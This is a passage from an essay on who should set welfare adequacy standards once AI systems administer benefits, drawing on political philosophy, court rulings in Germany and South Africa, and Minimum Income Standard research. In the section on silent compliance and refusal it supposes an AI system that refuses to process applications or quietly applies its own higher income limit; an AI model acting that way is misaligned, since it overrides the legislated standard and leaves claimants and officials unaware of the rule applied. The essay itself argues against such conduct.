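A more serious objection is that advice binds nobody. An economist needs no authority to recommend a higher benefit, because the minister can ignore her, and it is unclear why a language model should need any. But in welfare administration the advice often becomes the decision, because officials may have no time to question a score, and some rules require them to treat an automated check as conclusive.

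The objection largely succeeds when an adviser asks a language model what the law ought to be, because the model can set out arguments for a different standard without imposing it on anyone. But the minister knows the economist's politics and can consult another economist with different views, whereas one model may advise thousands of offices with the same leaning in each, and AI advice can shift people's choices. These are good reasons for the model to disclose the standard behind a recommendation and show what other standards would imply, but they do not show that it must treat the present law as correct. The argument therefore supports full deference when the model helps administer the law, but only disclosure when it advises on policy.

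Political philosophers have long disputed whether imposing a standard requires authority or only being right. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that one person normally has authority over another if the other would act better by following that person's directives than by relying on their own judgement. On this view, a model that understood poverty better than any parliament might have the authority to set the standard. David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) rejects the inference from knowing better to having authority. A doctor may know best what you should eat, but that does not entitle her to make you eat it. Raz also accepted that on some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well.

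It would also be hard in practice to check whether a model's estimate of how much is enough is better than a parliament's. We would need an agreed standard of what enough is, and people disagree about that.

Another objection is that developers cannot avoid setting standards, because a model has to respond somehow when the law does not settle a question, and training determines how. Gabriel (2020) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that developers do not avoid this choice by letting a model learn values from examples, since they still have to choose whose examples to use. But the fact that developers have this influence does not show that they are entitled to it. Civil servants who design forms also have influence, which is one reason they are accountable to a minister.

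Surveying 100,000 people and training a model on the majority view would not give a developer the authority to set the standard. The survey would be useful evidence of public opinion, but a claimant who lost money as a result could not vote the developer out or appeal to a tribunal against the survey. Publishing the rules for a model's behaviour lets people see the developer's choice, but it doesn't give the developer the authority to make it. A legislature can delegate part of the decision to a company, as it does to agencies, but the company's authority then comes from the legislature, which can withdraw it.

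### Fair procedures and human flourishing

Gabriel asks who has the right to decide which principles developers build into all kinds of AI. In his view, the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true moral theory. He considers three ways of finding them. The first is to look for principles that different moral outlooks already support, such as human rights. The second is to work out which principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in society. The third is to combine people's actual views through voting or similar methods.

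These procedures differ in how precisely they can set a standard for benefits. Human rights include an adequate standard of living, but no treaty sets the weekly income this requires. Rawls thought that people behind the veil of ignorance would give priority to the worst off, while the economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to defend maximising average utility. Voting can produce an exact figure, and in a democracy the legislature has often voted on one already. Gabriel's approach therefore fits well with deferring to the legislature in welfare administration. The developer of a general model has more left to decide, because its users live under many legislatures.

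Gabriel also doubts that developers can build a system and then give it any values they like. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a numerical reward, which is closer to utilitarianism than to the view that people should have enough. An agency that asks for a system that applies a minimum threshold may get one whose training favours the largest total benefit.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to do more than follow fair rules. They work at universities and at companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that AI safety research has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on mental illness. A system can pass every safety check and still flatter or distract its users. They propose that developers also aim at flourishing, which they describe broadly to include health, life satisfaction,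 meaning, character and close relationships. This aim might prevent failures such as flattery, which developers now correct one at a time, but that is still a hypothesis.

The proposal acknowledges that it could turn into paternalism if a system had hidden values and nudged everyone towards them. Its safeguard is consent. Individuals and communities would decide what flourishing means for them, and users could authorise a system to hold them to their long-term goals.

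Deferring to the user's own idea of a good life works well for a personal assistant. If Owen asks one to remind him about the clinic every morning, nobody else has to accept his idea of a good life. A benefits office, however, has one budget for many people. Owen and Ruth might each prefer a standard that puts their own claim first, and Owen's consent cannot authorise the office to apply his standard to her. Laukkonen and colleagues also recommend many legitimate centres of oversight rather than one. That is compatible with deference where each centre has its own jurisdiction, as a city council and a national government do, but somebody still has to set a common standard within each jurisdiction.

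### Who writes the list of capabilities

Capability theorists have debated a similar problem for two decades. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), Amartya Sen accepted lists of capabilities but rejected a single permanent one drawn up by theorists without public discussion. He argued that the right list depends on its purpose and on social conditions, and that discussion can change people's minds about what matters.

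Martha Nussbaum thinks this leaves a theory of justice with too little content. Some freedoms are harmful, such as a company's freedom to pollute, and a theory that merely recommends more freedom gives a state no way to decide which ones to protect. She intends her ten capabilities to guide constitutions, which protect some entitlements from repeal by an ordinary majority.

Rutger Claassen defends the philosopher in *Making Capability Lists* (2011). His argument has four steps:

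1. Doubts about whether philosophers know enough to write a list are different from doubts about whether they are entitled to.
2. The democratic position needs some philosophy of its own, in particular a theory of democracy. For example, it has to say what people must be able to do before their vote counts as a fair one.
3. A philosopher who publishes a list does not bypass the democratic process, and in fact respects it more than the democratic position does.
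4. Philosophers who connect their lists to real public debates may, ironically, attract more political criticism for it.

The fourth step matters for AI developers who consult the public. A list presented as what people think can seem to compete with the decision those people make themselves, whereas a list signed by one philosopher is clearly a proposal.

Byskov (2017), in *Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities*, replies that contrasting philosophy with democracy is unhelpful. In Byskov's view, philosophers overestimate how much theory is needed to select capabilities, while defenders of democracy could learn from the problems philosophers raise. Byskov concludes that philosophy should strengthen the democratic process. To add an example, philosophers could point out a contradiction in a draft list before people vote on it.

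Some philosophers who want to combine the two kinds of list would give them equal weight, with a rule for breaking ties in emergencies. Such a rule is clearly necessary if, after a flood, one list favours excellent shelter for some people and the other favours basic shelter for everyone, because leaving the conflict unresolved would help nobody. Equal weight is harder to justify, because it gives a few theorists as much say as the whole population that has to live with the result.

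Claassen has the stronger argument about proposals. Anyone may suggest a list, since a suggestion takes no decision away from citizens. By the same reasoning, a language model may draft a list for a parliamentary committee. But if software applies its own list to Ruth's claim, citizens have had no chance to reject that list, so his defence of the philosopher does not support such software.

### Legislatures, courts and other candidates

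| Body | Case for giving it the decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Answers to voters and controls the budget | Can neglect claimants who are few or unpopular |
| Courts | Protect individuals against a majority | Have little expertise in budgets, and voters cannot remove the judges |
| Deliberating public | Gives ordinary people time and evidence | Involves few people, who seldom have legal power |
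| Claimants | Know what living on the payment is like | Have a direct interest in the result |
| Experts | Know about nutrition, disability and prices | Cannot settle by expertise how much is enough |
| Developers | Understand the system and have to choose its defaults | Do not answer to the people affected |

The legislature has the best claim to set the standard, because distribution takes money from some people to give it to others, and both groups can vote. The people with the most at stake may still lose every vote. This is a reason to limit what a legislature can decide and to make it listen to claimants and experts, but it doesn't give any of the other bodies a better claim to the final decision.

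Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set out one version of such limits in its *Hartz IV* judgment of 9 February 2010, named after the reform that created the country's basic benefit for jobseekers. A single adult then received €359 a month plus housing costs. The court held that human dignity, together with the constitution's commitment to a social state, gives everyone a right to a subsistence minimum that covers physical survival and some participation in social, cultural and political life. The constitution doesn't specify an amount, so the legislature has to set one, and it has more freedom in deciding how much to provide for participation than for survival.

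The judges objected to how the government had calculated the €359 benefit, though they did not find the amount plainly too low. The government had started from a survey of what the poorest fifth of single-person households spent, which the court accepted as a method, but had then made deductions it could not justify. For instance, it had reduced some amounts on account of furs and gliders without checking whether poor households bought any. It had also left out education. Under the original rules, a child under 14 received 60 per cent of the adult amount, although nobody had investigated what children need. The court required a transparent procedure with reliable figures and gave the legislature until the end of the year.

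The new adult rate was €364, an increase of only €5, and in 2014 the court held that the revised system was still constitutional. A duty to give reasons may therefore do little to raise claimants' incomes. When an amount was plainly inadequate, however, the court has ordered higher payments itself. It did this in 2012 for asylum seekers, whose benefits the legislature had not raised since 1993 although prices had risen by more than 30 per cent. The order applied until a new law was in force.

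A transparent method also lets an AI system that defers to an official standard tell people more about it. A system that applies the German rate can explain which survey and deductions produced it, so a claimant can see what to challenge. The system could cite only the rate itself if a minister had simply picked it.

All of this assumes that the legislature has a sound claim to authority. That claim is much weaker where elections are not free, and an AI system that defers to the law there may merely serve whoever holds power.

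### South Africa's R370 grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant shows how deference can help people in poverty and where it falls short. The government introduced the grant in May 2020, during the pandemic, to pay unemployed adults 350 rand (R350) a month. It has paid R370, or about $23, since April 2024. Applicants qualify only if their income is R624 a month or less.

Both figures are below the cost of food. Statistics South Africa's *National Poverty Lines* (2026) puts the food poverty line at R868 per person per month, the cost of getting 2,100 kilocalories a day from the foods that poor households typically eat. On the agency's current series, the grant has fallen from 58 per cent of the line in 2020 to 43 per cent now.

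Statistics South Africa explains that it did not design its poverty lines to set grants or eligibility limits, although they can inform such decisions. An AI system that replaced the legal income limit with R868 on its own would depart from the law and treat a statistical benchmark as though somebody had already decided that it should govern payments.

In April 2022, the government moved the grant from disaster law to ordinary social assistance law. It accepted applications only online, cut the income limit from R595 to R350, and let an automated check of bank accounts override government databases. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March to 5.6 million in April, according to a High Court judgment (Twala, 2025). A legal challenge led the government to raise the limit to R624 later that year.

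In *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the fall to the digital process. The figures do not establish this, because the lower income limit took effect at the same time. Applications also fell, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, and officials approved about 69 per cent of them in both months, so the immediate drop came from fewer people applying. That could reflect the online-only rule, the lower limit or both, but it is not evidence that the bank check began to reject a larger share of applicants.

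The bank check counted all the money that entered an applicant's account as income, including loans and money held for someone else. Some applicants shared an account with relatives. The agency that runs the grant had called the check a blunt instrument in its own reports. The database checks were also unreliable, because people stayed on government records after leaving a job or a course.

### The ruling and the government's defence

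The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants sued the government in 2023. On 23 January 2025, Judge Twala ruled largely in their favour. He held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and that financial support counts against an applicant only if it is regular and the applicant has a legal right to it. He declared invalid the online-only rule, the database checks, the bank checks and a rule that barred new evidence on appeal.

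He also declared the R370 grant and the R624 limit unconstitutional, because the government had let both lose value without an adequate explanation. The limit had originally matched the 2021 food poverty line, and nobody had explained why the government dropped the link. Like the German judges, he left the new amounts to the executive. He ordered the minister of social development to produce a plan within four months, taking account of inflation and the poverty lines. He cited an earlier ruling that courts owe decision-makers respect because of the separation of powers, not out of courtesy.

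The government had defended the grant as temporary relief that it could not afford to expand. It was already spending R250 billion a year on social grants, and the National Treasury said not counting loans and gifts as income would cost up to R60 billion more a year. The Treasury considered the bank check the most reliable proof of income available for such a large programme, and said appeals could correct mistakes.

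GroundUp's *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* reports that Twala gave the government leave to appeal because the case was complex and serious. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Treasury's lawyer said what the claimants wanted would cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year, and accused the High Court of directing public spending. A lawyer for the department warned that replacing automation with human checks for some 15 million people on the system would cause "administrative paralysis".

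The judges repeatedly asked why people who could not afford a phone could not apply at an office. In response to the cost estimates, the claimants' lawyer said that the Treasury had presented only the most expensive options, and that the R20 increase in 2024 had cost about R2 billion, less than 1 per cent of the social assistance budget. According to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, the claimants also argued that a third of database checks were wrong and that 99 per cent of appeals failed. If those figures are right, appeals correct very few mistakes.

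On 25 November, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that the court had still not ruled and that the government was delaying a permanent replacement for the grant until it did. About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028.

The separation of powers is a stronger defence of the amounts than of the bank check. How much to spend on which group is a political decision, and the High Court mostly treated it as one, but judges routinely decide what a word such as "income" means in a regulation.

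### When the software is wrong and when the law is too low

Suppose Thandi earns R400 a month cleaning, and her sister pays R300 into her account to buy school shoes for the sister's children. Johan earns R750 a month from regular work.

| Test | Thandi | Johan |
|---|---|---|
| Bank check, R624 limit | Refused, with R700 in deposits | Refused, with R750 in deposits |
| High Court's meaning of income, R624 limit | Qualifies, with R400 | Refused, with R750 |
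| High Court's meaning of income, R868 limit | Qualifies | Qualifies |

If the High Court has read the law correctly, the system was wrong to refuse Thandi, because its check departed from the lawful standard. An auditor could show this by comparing the software with the rule. The system was right to refuse Johan under the present limit, even though he has too little for an adequate diet. Improving the software would not help him, and only the government, under pressure from voters or a court, has the authority to change the limit.

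If the Supreme Court of Appeal decides in the pending appeal that "income" does include every deposit, the bank check will have followed the law in Thandi's case. She will be no better off, but her complaint will be against the standard and no longer against the software.

Deference protects people in Thandi's position more than people in Johan's, and its critics are right to object to this. But the alternative is a system that quietly raises Johan's limit and might also lower someone else's. Neither claimants nor voters would know which standard it was using.

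### Silent compliance, disclosure and refusal

One option for a system that has to apply a limit as low as R624 is silent compliance, where it tells Johan only that he does not qualify. He cannot tell whether the system misread his bank account or the law excludes him, so he does not know whether to appeal or to write to his representative. Officials also cannot tell from the records which refusals leave someone hungry.

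Under compliance with disclosure, the system still refuses Johan's application. It tells him that his income of R750 exceeds the R624 limit set by the regulations and that the limit is being challenged in court, and it explains how he can appeal. In a case like Thandi's, it passes the file to a person and reports that the result depends on whether a single deposit counts as income. It could also report to the department how many of the people it refuses have incomes below the food poverty line.

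A minister would be justified in complaining that the benefits system was being used to campaign if it told every claimant that the limit was cruel. The complaint is much weaker if the system gives facts that a claimant needs to challenge a decision, or that a department needs to review its own rule. The agency should decide in advance which facts to include, so that the system does not choose them case by case.

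Disclosure also preserves an official's chance to notice that a rule has produced an absurd result, a safeguard that automation can remove. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) described how front-line officials shape policy through the discretion they use with individual clients. Some use it kindly and others with prejudice, so discretion is a poor substitute for a fair rule. But a system can keep the safeguard without making exceptions of its own by sending cases with absurd results to someone with the legal power to make an exception.

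A system that refused to process applications under a limit it treated as unjust would delay payments to the roughly 8 million people who do qualify. If it instead processed applications but paid people like Johan, whom the limit excludes, it would be substituting its own standard. Because the regulations cap total spending on the grant, those payments could in principle use up the money before it reached someone poorer.

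Refusal is right in a narrower set of cases. Sometimes no valid standard remains, for instance because the highest court has struck down a rule that the agency wants to keep using. Sometimes the request itself departs from the standard. If an official asked a language model to design a form that would discourage eligible people from applying, the model should decline, since nobody with authority has decided that those people should go without. The German jurist Gustav Radbruch proposed a test for the hardest cases in 1946, after the Nazi period. He argued that enacted law takes priority even when it is unjust, unless its conflict with justice becomes intolerable. A rule that denied food aid to an ethnic minority would fail that test. Reasonable people disagree about whether a grant worth 43 per cent of the cost of food also fails it, which is a reason for the system to apply the rule openly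 while courts and voters contest it.

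## What people agree on when they deliberate about a decent life

Judges in Germany and South Africa ordered governments to justify their benefit rates, but they did not list everything a decent minimum contains. Several research projects have asked members of the public what it contains, having them discuss the question in groups and hear each other's reasons before they decide. The social policy scholar Robert Walker argued in 1987 that opinion polls on poverty, by contrast, require immediate answers to complicated questions that most people have thought little about. He worried that respondents would say what they thought the experts wanted to hear, and that a poll would miss the discussion through which people reach an informed consensus.

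### How the Minimum Income Standard works

Britain's Minimum Income Standard (MIS) is a set of household budgets that researchers, now at Loughborough University, have built from such discussions since 2008. In *A minimum income standard for Britain*, Bradshaw, Middleton and Davis report that the first groups defined the minimum as food, clothes and shelter, along with "the opportunities and choices necessary to participate in society". Later groups have used the same definition.

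The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026* (2026), published by the charity that funds the research, describes the method:

1. The researchers recruit each group from one type of household, with a mix of social and ethnic backgrounds. Pensioners decide what pensioners need, and parents decide for parents and children.
2. Participants consider an imaginary person in that situation and not themselves. They picture walking through the person's home, then turn to needs outside it.
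3. They draw up a list from scratch, including the quality of each item, how long it should last and where to buy it.
4. Experts check parts of the list. A nutritionist turns the group's example meals into a weekly menu that meets healthy eating guidelines, and an energy specialist calculates the fuel a home requires.
5. New groups check and amend the result. If one group cannot settle a point, later groups take it up.
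6. The researchers price everything at named shops and suppliers.

New groups rebuild the list from scratch every four years, most recently in 2024, and other groups review it halfway through each cycle. In a review, an item changes only if participants give a clear reason and reach consensus. Otherwise it stays the same, and the researchers update its price.

In a Bristol discussion about what counts as a need, one man suggested that hair braiding was a luxury. A woman replied that her children, who have mixed heritage, needed braiding but not extensions. The budget covers a monthly visit to a hairdresser, which can include braiding. Internet access has counted as essential for every type of household since 2014, although Doyal and Gough's list alone could not determine whether it was.

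The MIS draws on both needs and capabilities. Groups must separate needs from wants, but their definition of the minimum refers to opportunities and choices. The result is a sum of money, so an agency can use it to determine what income a household requires, but not whether the people in it can turn that income into the life the groups had in mind.

### What the 2026 budgets require

For the 2026 review, 13 groups of seven to nine people met in cities such as Cardiff, Leeds and Edinburgh. They kept most of the list unchanged, including clothing. They gave pensioners the same £200 a year for extra health care that younger adults already had, because waits for services such as physiotherapy remain long. They also added a £5.99 streaming subscription for working-age adults without children. Some participants could manage with free programmes, while others said that people who miss popular series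 get left out of conversations.

The last two columns of the table compare each household's income with its budget, after housing and childcare costs.

| Household | Gross annual income needed | Share of the budget met by out-of-work benefits or the state pension | Share met by full-time work on the minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single working-age adult | £31,500 | 24% | 73% |
| Lone parent, two children | £67,600 | 36% | 67% |
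| Couple, two children | £77,400 | 28% | 80% |
| Single pensioner | £21,300 | 90% | – |

The lone parent's figure is so high because full-time childcare costs £272 a week and Universal Credit falls as earnings rise. Pensioners come much closer to the minimum than anyone else who relies on the state. They were already better off in 2008, when Bradshaw and colleagues found that out-of-work benefits covered 42 per cent of a single adult's budget, while a pensioner couple on means-tested benefits had 5 per cent more than the minimum. The single adult's figure has since fallen to 24 per cent, but lower benefits explain only part of the fall, because the 2026 calculation also counts the part of the rent that benefits don't cover.

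The budgets also imply how much different households need relative to each other. In 2008 the official poverty measure treated a pensioner couple as needing 72 per cent more than a single working-age adult, excluding housing costs. In the groups' budgets the difference was 27 per cent, according to Bradshaw and colleagues, and in the 2026 budgets it is 31 per cent. An AI system that ranked households by how far they fall below the official poverty line would therefore give pensioner couples a stronger claim, relative to single adults, than one that used the MIS.

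Neither would help Ben much, because the MIS assumes reasonably good health. It includes some money for taxis, but not the extra £30 a week that he spends because of his disability. An agency that adopted the MIS as its threshold would have to add such costs separately.

### When an adequate home is out of reach

The main change in 2026 concerned housing. Earlier groups had agreed that pensioners and families with children could live decently in social housing, which councils and housing associations let at low rents. The new groups still thought it adequate, but no longer believed households could get it within a reasonable time. A lone father in Cardiff, whose son is disabled, said the estimated wait was at least eight years. Every budget is now based on a private tenancy, as those for working-age adults without children already were.

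The change raised the rent in the budgets by 50 per cent for families with children and by 34 per cent for pensioner couples. With social housing, the lone parent in the table would need to earn £59,800 a year instead of £67,600, and out-of-work benefits would cover 44 per cent of the family's budget instead of 36 per cent. The published figure for 2025, which assumed social housing, was 43 per cent. The apparent fall from 43 to 36 per cent comes entirely from the new assumption, and a language model that quoted both figures without mentioning it would wrongly suggest that benefits had become much less adequate for the same family in the same home.

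A public standard can thus change with scarcity even when people's idea of an adequate home stays the same. In Gough's terms, the need for housing has not changed, but the satisfier has. Participants accepted private renting despite complaining about damp, slow repairs and landlords who sell up. In this case scarcity raised the income people need, even though the new budget pays for a less secure home. Scarcity could also lower a standard if participants stopped listing something because nobody they knew could get it.

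The groups did not always consider whether people could get the services in the budget. They described NHS dentists who turned patients away, and one woman mentioned an £800 private root canal, but the dental budget includes only NHS charges. A household that cannot find an NHS dentist may need more income than the Minimum Income Standard (MIS) sets.

A government can therefore also bring people closer to the MIS without paying them more. If it built enough social housing that future groups considered such housing obtainable again, the income required to meet the standard would fall.

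### Ireland's Minimum Essential Standard of Living

Ireland has a similar standard, the Minimum Essential Standard of Living. Groups of the public again agree on what people need to live with dignity, and researchers compare the cost of meeting those needs with welfare payments for 145 example households. According to the research programme's website, budgeting.ie (2026), welfare provides an adequate income in only one in five of these cases, and in 35 per cent it meets less than 90 per cent of the cost. This is a large improvement on 2023, when welfare was adequate in one case in 20 and met less than 90 per cent of the cost in 75 per cent of cases. Households with a child aged 12 or over now make up 94 per cent of the cases below the 90 per cent mark. These figures are shares of the example households, not of the Irish population, because some types of household are much more common than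 others.

The Irish programme has separate baskets for urban households, which include natural gas, and rural households, which include heating oil. In the year to March 2026, the price of heating oil rose by 72 per cent, while the price of natural gas fell by 3 per cent. The cost of the whole standard rose by 3.8 per cent on average. An agency that raised a single national threshold by that average would leave rural households that heat with oil further below what they need.

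### Choosing a principle without knowing one's place

A budget sets out what a household needs, but it doesn't settle how a society should share income between those who have enough and those who do not. For *Choosing Justice* (1992), Frohlich and Oppenheimer put that question to groups of students in the United States, Canada and Poland, which was then under communist rule. They tested whether people behind a veil of ignorance would put the worst-off person first, as Rawls had predicted, or maximise the average, as Harsanyi had.

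Participants, usually five at a time, first learned about four principles and took a test on them. The test included these four distributions of annual income, each of which is best under a different principle.

| Distribution | Highest income | Lowest income | Average income | Principle that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | Highest average |
| B | $19,000 | $13,000 | $16,000 | Highest floor |
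| C | $26,000 | $11,000 | $18,000 | Highest average with a gap of at most $16,000 between top and bottom |
| D | $29,000 | $12,000 | $19,000 | Highest average with a floor of at least $11,500 |

In most versions, each student then made four practice choices for real money and drew a slip from a bag to find out their income class. They received $1 for every $10,000 of income. Next, the group discussed which principle to adopt, for about 25 minutes on average, and voted by secret ballot. If they agreed unanimously, the experimenters paid them from a distribution that fitted their principle and gave each member a random place in it. Otherwise, the experimenters picked the distribution at random too.

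Of the 88 groups, 81 chose a principle, and 63 of those (78 per cent) chose the highest average income with a guaranteed floor. Ten chose the highest average without a floor, seven limited the gap between top and bottom, and only one chose Rawls's principle. The seven groups that did not agree were all in Poland, where the experimenters asked groups to vote after five minutes and gave them no second chance to agree.

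The transcripts suggest that participants wanted to protect people from destitution without discouraging work. One student wanted to be rich but added, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry." In 18 of the groups, members knew they would have to earn their money, which they did by correcting spelling mistakes. The experimenters taxed the higher earners to pay for whatever the group had chosen. Even so, 15 of these groups chose an income floor, and none chose the highest average income alone.

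The favoured principle is close to the view that people should have enough and that inequality above that level does not matter. But the experiment made agreement easier by letting each group set its own floor. North American groups chose amounts from $2,000 to $23,400 a year. Their average was a little above $10,000, the poverty level that Frohlich and Oppenheimer used for comparison, while the Polish average was $19,733. In the table, a floor of $5,000 leads to A, as maximising the average does, while a floor of $12,500 leads to B, as maximising the lowest income does. Two groups could therefore agree on the principle and still disagree about which distribution is fair.

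Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated the experiment with AI agents, using language models in place of the students. The agents favoured the same principle as the human groups, but their choices were much more concentrated on it. Their judgements also varied with the underlying model and the language of their persona descriptions. An AI panel would therefore be a poor substitute for a panel of the public, because it can overstate how much people agree and its answer can change with the model.

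### Capabilities and poverty in the public's own terms

Both projects so far measure a decent life in money. In *"Operationalizing" the Capability Approach as a Basis for Equality and Human Rights Monitoring in Twenty-first-century Britain* (2011), Tania Burchardt and Polly Vizard describe how they developed a list of capabilities in two stages. They first derived a core list from international human rights treaties. Members of the public, including people from groups at high risk of discrimination and disadvantage, then discussed what to add and how to refine it. The resulting list has ten areas:

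- life
- health
- physical security
- legal security
- education and learning
- standard of living
- productive and valued activities
- individual, family and social life
- participation, influence and voice
- identity, expression and self-respect.

For each area, the framework measures what people achieve, whether others treat them with dignity, and how much choice and control they have. Britain's equality regulator adopted it to monitor inequality between groups.

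The procedure is a compromise between Nussbaum, who wants a list that majorities cannot easily repeal, and Sen, who wants public discussion to shape it. The treaties protect items that matter mainly to unpopular minorities, such as fair treatment by the police. They also weaken any claim that the public chose the list, because the discussions began from a core that others had written. The list names areas of life but doesn't set how much of each is enough. An agency using it would consider Ruth's dependence on her relatives as well as Owen's damp cottage, but could not use it to decide whether to help Ruth or Owen first.

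*The Hidden Dimensions of Poverty* (2019), by Rachel Bray and colleagues, gave people in poverty a larger role. The anti-poverty movement ATD Fourth World and researchers at Oxford University ran the study in Bangladesh, Bolivia, France, Tanzania, the United Kingdom and the United States. People with experience of poverty, professionals who work with them and academics first met separately, and each group produced its own account of what poverty is. They then compared the accounts and negotiated a common one. Nine dimensions emerged in all six countries:

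| Type | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Core experience | Disempowerment; suffering in body, mind and heart; struggle and resistance |
| Relations with others | Institutional maltreatment; social maltreatment; unrecognised contributions |
| Privations | Lack of decent work; insufficient and insecure income; material and social deprivation |

A household budget can cover at most the last row. Institutional maltreatment is especially relevant to welfare administration, because an agency can pay people the right amount and still mistreat them. Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly accused people of fraud, a harm that income standards do not measure and repayment does not fully undo. The study does not assign weights or thresholds to the dimensions, so it is better suited to finding what a standard has missed than to ranking claimants.

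### The disagreement that remains

Some differences between the budgets reflect different needs. Parents, for example, included a second-hand car because buses do not reach some of their children's activities, while adults without children settled for a bus pass. But parents never have to defend the car to pensioners, since each group discusses only its own type of household. The MIS therefore shows what people in each type of household agree they need, but not whether the public as a whole would accept every budget.

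National differences are just as hard to judge. Researchers have used the MIS method in France, Japan, Singapore, Mexico and other countries, with each country's own definition of the minimum. A higher budget in one country may reflect higher prices, weaker public services or a more generous idea of a decent life.

Class may divide people less than one would expect. *Multidimensional adult and child poverty in India* (Pomati, 2024) reports a survey that found similar levels of agreement about necessities across caste, education, religion and location. These necessities included three meals a day, school uniforms, social activities and savings. Because this was a survey, group pressure cannot explain the agreement. But people who agree that savings are a necessity can still disagree about how much to save, or whether savings matter more than a school uniform. The MIS provides even less evidence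 about class, because a mixed group produces a single list and the resulting budget doesn't show disagreements within the group.

Political views made a small difference in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments. Republican supporters were somewhat more likely to favour the highest average at the start, with a correlation of 0.21. The students' background and attitudes explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in their initial support for a floor. The researchers used this weak relationship to argue that the setting had made people impartial, but university students who volunteer for an experiment are a narrow group.

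People who don't know what their own place will be have one less reason for bias, but they can still disagree about what is fair. In an experiment reported in UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile*, some participants were prompted to state their moral views behind a veil of ignorance. They became less selfish but more divided, because they followed their different ideals of fairness more closely. Telling them what their peers had chosen did not undo the division. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups, by contrast, had to reach a unanimous decision if they wanted any control over how the money was shared.

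### Whether the method produces the agreement

Critics can reasonably say that these projects find consensus because they are designed to. In an MIS review, an item stays unchanged if participants cannot agree on it, so the published list does not show which items they supported and which they failed to agree on. Every group also starts from the definition that the first groups wrote in 2008.

There is evidence that discussion changes people's preferences for reasons other than good arguments. Ferreira, in *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences*, reports that ten minutes of written group discussion made participants' preferences more egalitarian, and had a larger effect than deliberating alone. Those who stood to lose from equality seem to have changed mainly because they came to identify with the group. Persuasion appears to have mattered more for people whose own payments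 were not at stake. Identifying with others may be a good way to start taking their needs seriously, but it can also lead people to agree to things they would reject a week later in different company.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's data weaken the objection. They scored each principle from 0 to 30 according to how highly participants ranked it. The floor principle averaged 24.2 before the group decision and 26.0 afterwards, so most of its support did not come from the discussion. The evidence is weaker for the MIS, because its researchers do not publish participants' views from before they met. In *The minimum income standard as a benchmark of a 'participatory social minimum'*, Davis, Hirsch and Padley point to the MIS's consistent results over time. New people take part in every round and start from a blank list every fourth year, so this consistency is some evidence of a shared view, though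 it could also come from using the same definition and instructions each time. A stricter test would be for two teams to run separate groups from scratch, with differently worded definitions, and compare the lists. The researchers could also publish how many participants objected to each item.

### Small groups and outnumbered voices

The 2026 review involved roughly 100 people, far too few to estimate what percentage of the public considers a streaming subscription necessary. But MIS groups are meant to test the reasons for including an item, not to estimate percentages, and a good reason can come from one person. More than 160 groups have taken part since 2008, so a strange decision by one of them is unlikely to last. The small numbers still limit what can be concluded from the budgets. The main groups meet in towns and cities, and a need that affects one household in 50 may never come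 up. A large survey after each round could check whether people who did not take part accept the list and the reasons for it.

Another worry about mixed groups is that their poorest members may not speak openly. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Households living below a Minimum Income Standard* found that 37.5 per cent of people in the UK were below the standard in 2023/24, and 11.4 per cent had less than half of it. A group of eight that mirrored the population would include three people below the standard, only one of whom had less than half of it. That person might hesitate to tell better-off strangers what going without a washing machine is like.

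The imaginary case study helps a little, because participants can describe a need without admitting that it is their own. Mixed groups also have advantages. A group of only people in poverty might set the minimum too low, because people can adapt to hardship, and politicians would find it easier to dismiss that group's list as a set of demands. The ATD Fourth World study avoided some of these problems by having people in poverty form their views separately before they met the professionals. In a future MIS, people in poverty could likewise draft the list and mixed groups could review it.

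### Agreeing on a list and agreeing to pay for it

The MIS groups never have to say who should pay, whereas residents of the Indonesian villages had a fixed number of payments to allocate, so putting one family on the list meant leaving another off. An MIS participant could sincerely believe that every family needs a week at the seaside and still vote against the taxes that would pay for it. More than half of British children were below the standard in 2023/24, and a single adult without work would need about four times their current income after housing costs to reach it.

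The researchers do not present the MIS as a level at which the state must set benefits, or even as a poverty line. There is good reason to settle what people need before asking what the country can afford. If groups had to keep within a budget, they might drop the holiday because it was expensive, and nobody could tell whether they thought it unnecessary. Answering the two questions separately shows any gap between the answers.

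Frohlich and Oppenheimer's spelling task shows that people will sometimes agree to be taxed for a guaranteed income floor. But the sums were small, and the students did not know who would end up paying. Taxpayers usually have a fairly good idea of who will pay, so the experiment is weak evidence about how they would vote.

The groups' work is therefore best treated as evidence for a legislature, which, unlike the groups, has to find the money. Parliament might decide that it can afford benefits at 60 per cent of the MIS. An AI system that administered those benefits would apply that rate, and it could tell claimants and ministers which items on the public's list the payment does not cover.

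## What language models assume when no standard is given

An adviser who asks a language model how to share a budget without naming a standard leaves almost everything open, including what to measure, how much is enough and how to compare shortfalls. Little is left open if a legislature has already set benefits at, for example, 60 per cent of the Minimum Income Standard. Researchers have tested what models do without a stated standard by asking them to allocate money, goods or housing. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested, so each result describes particular systems at a particular date.

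### Four models and two welfare states

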